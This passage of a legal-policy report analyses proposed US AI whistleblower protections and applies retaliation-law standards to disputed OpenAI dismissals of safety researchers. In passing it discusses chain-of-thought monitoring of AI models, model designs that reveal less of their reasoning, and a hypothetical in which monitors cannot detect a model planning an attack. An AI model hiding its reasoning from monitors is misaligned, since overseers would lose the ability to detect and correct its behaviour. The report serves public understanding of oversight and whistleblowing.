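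| A former evaluator warns a federal agency, then the company bars them from a share sale | Unclear | Probably, on the same condition | Probably |
| An unpaid outside tester warns a federal agency, then loses access to the model | No | No | Yes |
| An employee goes to a newspaper without telling anyone first | No | No | Only if the danger is imminent and serious, or other channels seem futile or unsafe |

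The remaining proposals are narrower. One would protect reports that a company broke a state law on AI. Another would presume retaliation if a company punished someone within 90 days of a disclosure, unless the company could prove otherwise. California already has a similar rule.

A third proposal would help foreign employees, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. If a company withdrew its support for a whistleblower's visa, the government would let that person stay and work for up to two years, and longer while a complaint was pending. Some researchers may value this protection more than an award of double back pay. Gitau and colleagues also propose making deliberate retaliation a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison if the employee had warned of a substantial and specific danger.

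### Whether the amended bill would satisfy Hilton

Jacob Hilton wanted a binding promise not to retaliate and a guarantee of equal access to equity sales. A statute would meet part of the first demand better than any company policy, because a company could not withdraw it or add a disclaimer. The statute would also protect people who hold no equity.

The equity amendment would do little for the person Hilton had most in mind. Suppose a former employee with $2 million of vested units sends a warning to a regulator, and the company leaves them out of its next share sale. An award of double back pay would give them nothing, because they no longer work there and already own the units.

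A former employee excluded from a share sale would do better to rely on the bill's existing wording. The exclusion could count as discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", and a court could order the company to let them sell under "any other appropriate remedy". This reading is plausible, but no court has considered it. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "cancelling, repurchasing or restricting the sale of equity" to the list of forbidden retaliation.

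Even then, the former employee would have to show that the warning contributed to the exclusion. Hilton's guarantee avoids that dispute because it applies whatever the company's motive. It would also cover someone who had merely criticised the company in an interview, whereas the amended bill protects only disclosures about security lapses, violations and dangers. Employees would still need a contract, or a law governing share sales, to get equal access to those sales for everyone.

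### Objections to a federal law

According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul stopped the bill because he said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He wondered whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A senator could give the same reason for stopping Grassley's bill, S. 1792, which is also broad. Its definition of AI has five overlapping parts, and the bill applies to hospitals and banks as well as developers.

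But the bill would not require anyone to change how they build or use AI. A hospital could comply by not punishing the nurse. If Congress needs to understand AI better, it needs people inside the companies to talk to it. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligence. S. 1792 would protect employees who assisted such a committee's investigation. Without that protection, the committee might hear mostly from executives.

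Trade secrets are a better reason for concern, because an employee could take them to any of the 535 voting members of Congress. A senator could then read out the details of a dangerous test in debate, and the Constitution would prevent the company from suing the senator for it. Sarbanes-Oxley has allowed employees to report fraud to any member since 2002, but reports of fraud rarely contain information that would help someone build a weapon. Congress could reasonably require employees to send instructions for causing harm only to offices equipped to keep them secret, and still let employees tell any member that the danger exists.

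Small employers might also worry about weak claims. The airline procedure helps somewhat, because the Labor Department can dismiss a complaint that lacks basic evidence and order someone who files a frivolous one to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. But $1,000 would not deter many people. The 90-day presumption would make the problem worse, because it could encourage employees who expect to be fired for poor work to file a report first.

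Industry groups have put more effort into seeking a single national standard. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council both supported the Great American AI Act draft. Companies understandably don't want to write a different safety plan for every state, but there is much less reason to override state whistleblower laws, because a company that never punishes staff for reporting a danger complies with nearly all of them at once. S. 1792 would set a national minimum and has no preemption clause, so states could protect more people.

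## Proving retaliation, tested on disputed dismissals at OpenAI

Even if S. 1792 became law, a fired researcher would have to show that their warning contributed to the dismissal. Companies rarely admit to retaliation. AI researchers also handle valuable secrets, so an employer that wants to get rid of a critic can often find a rule the critic has broken. In other cases, the employer may have caught a real leaker who had also raised safety concerns. OpenAI has faced at least three disputes over such dismissals since 2024.

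### The steps of a claim

American retaliation laws differ in their details, but a worker generally has to establish four things:

1. They made a protected disclosure.
2. The people who decided to punish them knew about it, or at least suspected it.
3. The employer harmed them.
4. The disclosure helped to cause the harm.

The employer can then defend itself by arguing that it would have done the same thing anyway.

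People who report anonymously may have trouble with the second step. If a manager fires a researcher for missing deadlines without knowing that the researcher called the company hotline last week, the firing is not retaliation, even if the timing looks suspicious. Harm is usually easy to show, but causation is the hardest step because it depends on what other people were thinking.

### But-for causation and contributing factors

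Some laws require the worker to prove but-for causation, meaning that the employer would not have fired them if they had kept quiet. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 2013 to workers who suffer retaliation for complaining of discrimination. SB 53 uses the contributing-factor standard, as do Sarbanes-Oxley and California's section 1102.5. This standard is easier to meet because the worker need only show that the disclosure played some part in the decision. The employer can still win if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

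Wallen Lawson sold paint for the manufacturer PPG. He complained that his supervisor had told him to mis-tint slow-selling paint so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. PPG investigated and ended the practice, but the supervisor remained in charge of Lawson. Lawson was also missing his sales targets, and PPG later fired him. A federal judge ruled against him because he had not shown that PPG's complaints about his work were a pretext (a false excuse). In *Lawson v. PPG* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test for claims under section 1102.5. A worker can win even if the employer's stated reason is true, as long as the disclosure contributed to the firing and the employer cannot prove that it would have fired the worker for the stated reason alone.

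*Murray v. UBS* (2024) addressed whether a whistleblower must prove that the employer bore them ill will. Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, told his manager that colleagues on the trading desk were pressing him to slant it. UBS fired him soon afterwards. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jurors that they had to find "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that under Sarbanes-Oxley a worker has to prove only that the whistleblowing contributed to the employer's decision.

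After Murray's victory, the appeals court threw out the verdict again in 2025, 13 years after UBS fired him. This time it ruled that the judge had defined "contributing factor" too loosely.

The choice of standard matters most when the jury is unsure. Suppose jurors find that a researcher's warning played some part in the dismissal, but the researcher had also broken a rule on confidential information. The table shows who should win, depending on how likely the jurors think it is that the company would have fired the researcher anyway. Courts do not attach a number to "clear and convincing", so the 75% used in the table is an assumption.

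| Chance of dismissal without the warning | But-for causation | Contributing factor |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Researcher wins | Researcher wins |
| 60% | Company wins | Researcher wins |
| 90% | Company wins | Company wins |

### The dismissals of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is one of the best ways to catch a misbehaving model. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve it, and Jasmine Wang was a co-author. All three later worked on safety at OpenAI.

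In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, describes how Balesni tried to stop this. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had written a proposal against such designs, and Balesni posted it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Balesni and others then wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the new proposal before sharing it with him.

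Korbak dealt with Greenblatt too, because METR had hired Greenblatt to help it investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak says he complained internally that METR would not get enough access. He and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's system and on the encrypted messaging app Signal.

On 1 September, The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

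OpenAI's first public statement, quoted by Common Dreams, accused the researchers of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation. It told Korbak that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way, Balesni that he talked too much to outside safety groups, and Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. Wang replied that she had once needed that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She said she had then opened a sensitive message by mistake and immediately told the executive.

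The researchers responded on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being the source for The Information's story and wrote that they had coordinated with board members and senior executives on their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also asked OpenAI to honor its promise to bring in outside safety auditors and to keep its models' reasoning visible.

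OpenAI had already told staff in a memo that it strongly agreed with these recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. In a public note on 9 October, its research leaders said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express. The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, KJZZ reports. It has not publicly said what else they did.

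No lawsuit or settlement is publicly known. That doesn't rule out a claim, because OpenAI's arbitration agreement would normally keep one private.

### Whether talking to METR was protected

If one of the researchers did give METR or Greenblatt confidential information without permission, whistleblower law would almost certainly not protect the disclosure. According to Nolan, Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that he knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety groups, and that probably none should. Bullock added that this did not make the dismissals right, and that he would wait for more facts before judging them.

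Section 1102.5 protects a report to another employee who has authority to investigate the problem, even if making such reports is part of the worker's job. Korbak could try to argue that this covers reports to METR, which was doing the work of an internal investigator. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the attack and had made Korbak its main contact at OpenAI. But METR's researchers were not OpenAI employees, and a court would probably be reluctant to ignore the word "employee" in the statute.

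The three may not need this argument, because they deny sharing anything confidential. Their better claims concern what they told people inside OpenAI.

Balesni's recipients were suitable, because a senior executive or Pachocki would probably qualify under SB 53, but the subject of his report is more of a problem. SB 53 requires the danger to be "specific and substantial" unless the employee is reporting a violation, and a proposal that the whole industry avoid a type of design reads more like policy advice. A warning that OpenAI's monitors could no longer detect whether Astra was planning an attack would have been much easier to protect, and a warning that OpenAI was breaking a promise about monitoring in its published safety framework would have been easier still. The public has not seen exactly what Balesni or Korbak wrote.

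A different warning might support a stronger claim. According to a congressional letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), two OpenAI employees told executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin does not name the employees. Their concern was about an existing practice and specific models, so a court could more easily decide whether it met the legal standard.

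Wang's best-known act of dissent was signing the open letter that asked the US government to help slow AI development. That was a public statement, so SB 53 and section 1102.5 do not cover it. California also forbids employers from punishing workers for political activity, which its courts have interpreted to include supporting a cause. But Pachocki signed the same letter, so OpenAI is unlikely to have fired Wang for signing it.

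### Misconduct, pretext or mistake

If any of the three made a protected disclosure, they could easily show that they had suffered harm, and probably that OpenAI knew of their concerns, which they had raised with senior people and in public. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy to be allowed to say so, which suggests that OpenAI had tolerated his criticism until then.

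The timing supports both sides. OpenAI fired Balesni within about two months of his August proposal, but also within weeks of a serious leak. The three had criticised the company for months and kept their jobs, so the leak is the more obvious explanation for what changed in September.

But the leak and the warnings concerned the same subject, so someone who had argued inside OpenAI against models that hide their reasoning was a natural suspect when a newspaper reported that Astra hid its reasoning. The researchers could therefore argue that their warnings contributed to the dismissals by drawing the investigators' attention to them.

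A federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in *Koziara v. BNSF Railway* (2016). Michael Koziara reported an injury at work. While looking into the accident, his manager learned that he had taken used railway sleepers, and the company fired him for theft. The court held that setting off the events that led to his dismissal did not make the injury report a contributing factor in it. On that reasoning, OpenAI could investigate its critics because they were plausible suspects, as long as it punished them only for what it found.

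OpenAI's explanations are a weakness in its case. Judges often treat changing reasons as a sign of pretext, and OpenAI first accused the three of mishandling information, then alleged a "pattern of misconduct", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. These statements are vague, but they don't contradict each other. Wang's case is harder to understand, because an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with her access to the inbox itself, and the research leaders wrote that they were "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Either OpenAI believes she did something else, or it treated her much more harshly than its own description suggests.

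The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other staff. Its investigators questioned more people than the three it is known to have fired. If an engineer who never criticised the company also had disappearing chats with outsiders but kept their job, that would be strong evidence of retaliation. If OpenAI had fired uncritical engineers for the same thing, it would have a strong defence. Korbak said that disappearing messages were a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, so there should be many people to compare. OpenAI said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

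Emails could show whether Balesni had permission to speak to Greenblatt, and whether anyone discussed firing the three before the leak. METR and Greenblatt could also say what they received. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information. But he and METR, which has since hired him, have reasons to say they behaved properly.

Signal deletes the disappearing messages from every phone in the chat, so OpenAI cannot use them to prove a leak and the researchers cannot use them to disprove one. The legal standard could therefore decide the case. Under but-for causation, the researchers would bear most of the risk of the missing evidence, but under the contributing-factor standard, OpenAI would bear it once the researchers had shown that their warnings played a part.

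A third possibility is that OpenAI sincerely but wrongly believed the researchers had leaked its secrets. Balesni wrote after the Journal's article that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If so, the researchers would usually have no retaliation claim, even if all three are telling the truth about the leak, because an at-will employer can fire someone over an honest mistake of this kind.

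The researchers also suggested that OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. In October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company, which counts somewhat against this suggestion. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of its findings. According to thezvi, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, mainly because of OpenAI's history. That history justifies demanding an explanation, but it is not evidence of what happened in September.

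### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In April 2024, OpenAI fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, after an internal investigation described in Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI did too little to protect its model weights and technical secrets from foreign spies, and sent it to the board after a major security incident. He says human resources then gave him an official warning. Before OpenAI fired him, he recalls, interviewers asked about his views on safety and his team's "loyalty" to the company (thezvi, *OpenAI #8*). He says the supposed leak was a document on safety planning that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after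 removing anything he thought sensitive. He also says OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the memo.

OpenAI denied this in July 2024. It said that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it had dealt with the security incident and told the board about it before he joined.

Aschenbrenner could prove causation with little difficulty if a judge believed him. He says OpenAI admitted that it would not have fired him without the memo, which would satisfy even the but-for test. But his evidence is his memory of a conversation, and the company could call witnesses who remember it differently.

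He would probably have lost under section 1102.5 anyway, because weak security is not usually illegal. S. 1792 would help someone in his position a great deal, because it covers the kind of security lapse his memo described. The bill would not protect him for sending the planning document to outsiders, so OpenAI could still try to prove that it would have fired him for that alone.

### The safety executive

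In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The product was a version of ChatGPT that could write erotica. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her concerns, and that she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that she called the accusation "absolutely false".

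Section 1102.5 could protect her if she told her superiors that children would be able to get sexual material from ChatGPT, and reasonably believed that this would break the law. Only opposing a product is not a protected disclosure. SB 53 would not protect her, because the danger is far below its thresholds.

OpenAI's reason for firing her was at least specific, so an arbitrator could test it. The date of the discrimination complaint would be particularly important. If the male colleague complained before she objected to the launch, he was probably not helping anyone to retaliate. If he complained a few days afterwards, and someone who wanted the launch had encouraged him, her case would be much stronger. An arbitrator could also check whether other executives had kept their jobs after similar complaints.

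Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody could prove the executive's dismissal was retaliation. That may well be true of anyone outside the company, but it is not evidence that OpenAI retaliated. Her male colleague may have had a genuine grievance, and OpenAI had to take it seriously even if she was right about the product.

### A 90-day presumption of retaliation

A 90-day presumption is meant to help people like the executive. Gitau and colleagues propose one for S. 1792, modeled on a California law, SB 497.

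California's presumption has been in force since 2024. It covers reports protected by section 1102.5, so the executive could use it if she worked in California and her report qualified. It probably does not cover the whistleblower rules in SB 53, which are in a different chapter of the Labor Code.

Employers might object that the presumption would shield real misconduct, since a leaker who expects to be caught could file a safety complaint first. Even an honest employee who had broken important rules could become harder to fire.

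However, the presumption would probably be quite weak. In federal court, a presumption normally requires the other side only to produce evidence against it, and the worker still has to persuade the jury. OpenAI could respond to a claim by Korbak with its investigators' report and the policy that it says he broke. A company with good evidence of a leak would not be much worse off than it is now. The presumption would most affect companies that could not or would not give a reason for the dismissal.

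Safety researchers are a harder case because raising concerns is their job. Someone who reports a new danger every two months would always be within 90 days of their last report, so the presumption would apply to almost any dismissal. Congress could limit this by specifying that repeating a warning about the same problem does not restart the 90-day period.

A company can also avoid the presumption by waiting out the deadline. If a researcher makes a report on 1 March, the company can fire them in June without triggering it. Aschenbrenner's account suggests that a memo can cause trouble for its author long after it reaches the board. The EU's whistleblower directive has no such deadline. Once a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had proper grounds for its action.

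The EU rule protects whistleblowers better but is more expensive for employers who have done nothing wrong. The 90-day presumption is a reasonable compromise, but it would add less to S. 1792 than it might seem, because the bill already uses the contributing-factor standard and judges often accept close timing as evidence that a report contributed to the employer's decision.

### Written reasons and independent review

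The researchers fired in October say they never received a written explanation, although Balesni invited OpenAI to send one. Written reasons would have made the dispute much easier to resolve. If OpenAI had told Korbak that he sent a particular document to Greenblatt on a particular day, he could have looked for the message that authorised it. The company would also have found it harder to change its explanation later. A company that is still investigating might not want to reveal everything it knows, but it could name the alleged act and the rule it broke without identifying its sources.

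The rules also need to be clear before anyone breaks them. Anthropic, for example, told staff to share information with METR researchers working at the company, except for categories it thought were especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. Under a rule like that, Korbak would have known what he could say, and OpenAI would have had a stronger case if he had said more than it allowed. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI for similar clarity. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns.

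An independent reviewer could examine evidence that neither side can publish. They could read the investigators' file, interview the executives Balesni consulted, and compare the three with other staff who used Signal. METR could not do this because its own contacts are part of the dispute. A retired judge with access to a technical expert would be a better choice, provided both sides agreed on the person and OpenAI could not edit the conclusions. The reviewer still could not recover the missing messages and might have to report that the evidence was inconclusive.

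On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions seeking some of the same information, Constantin reports. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it serious enough to fire them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November, but as the minority party they could not force OpenAI to answer. From January their party will control the House committees, which can issue subpoenas.
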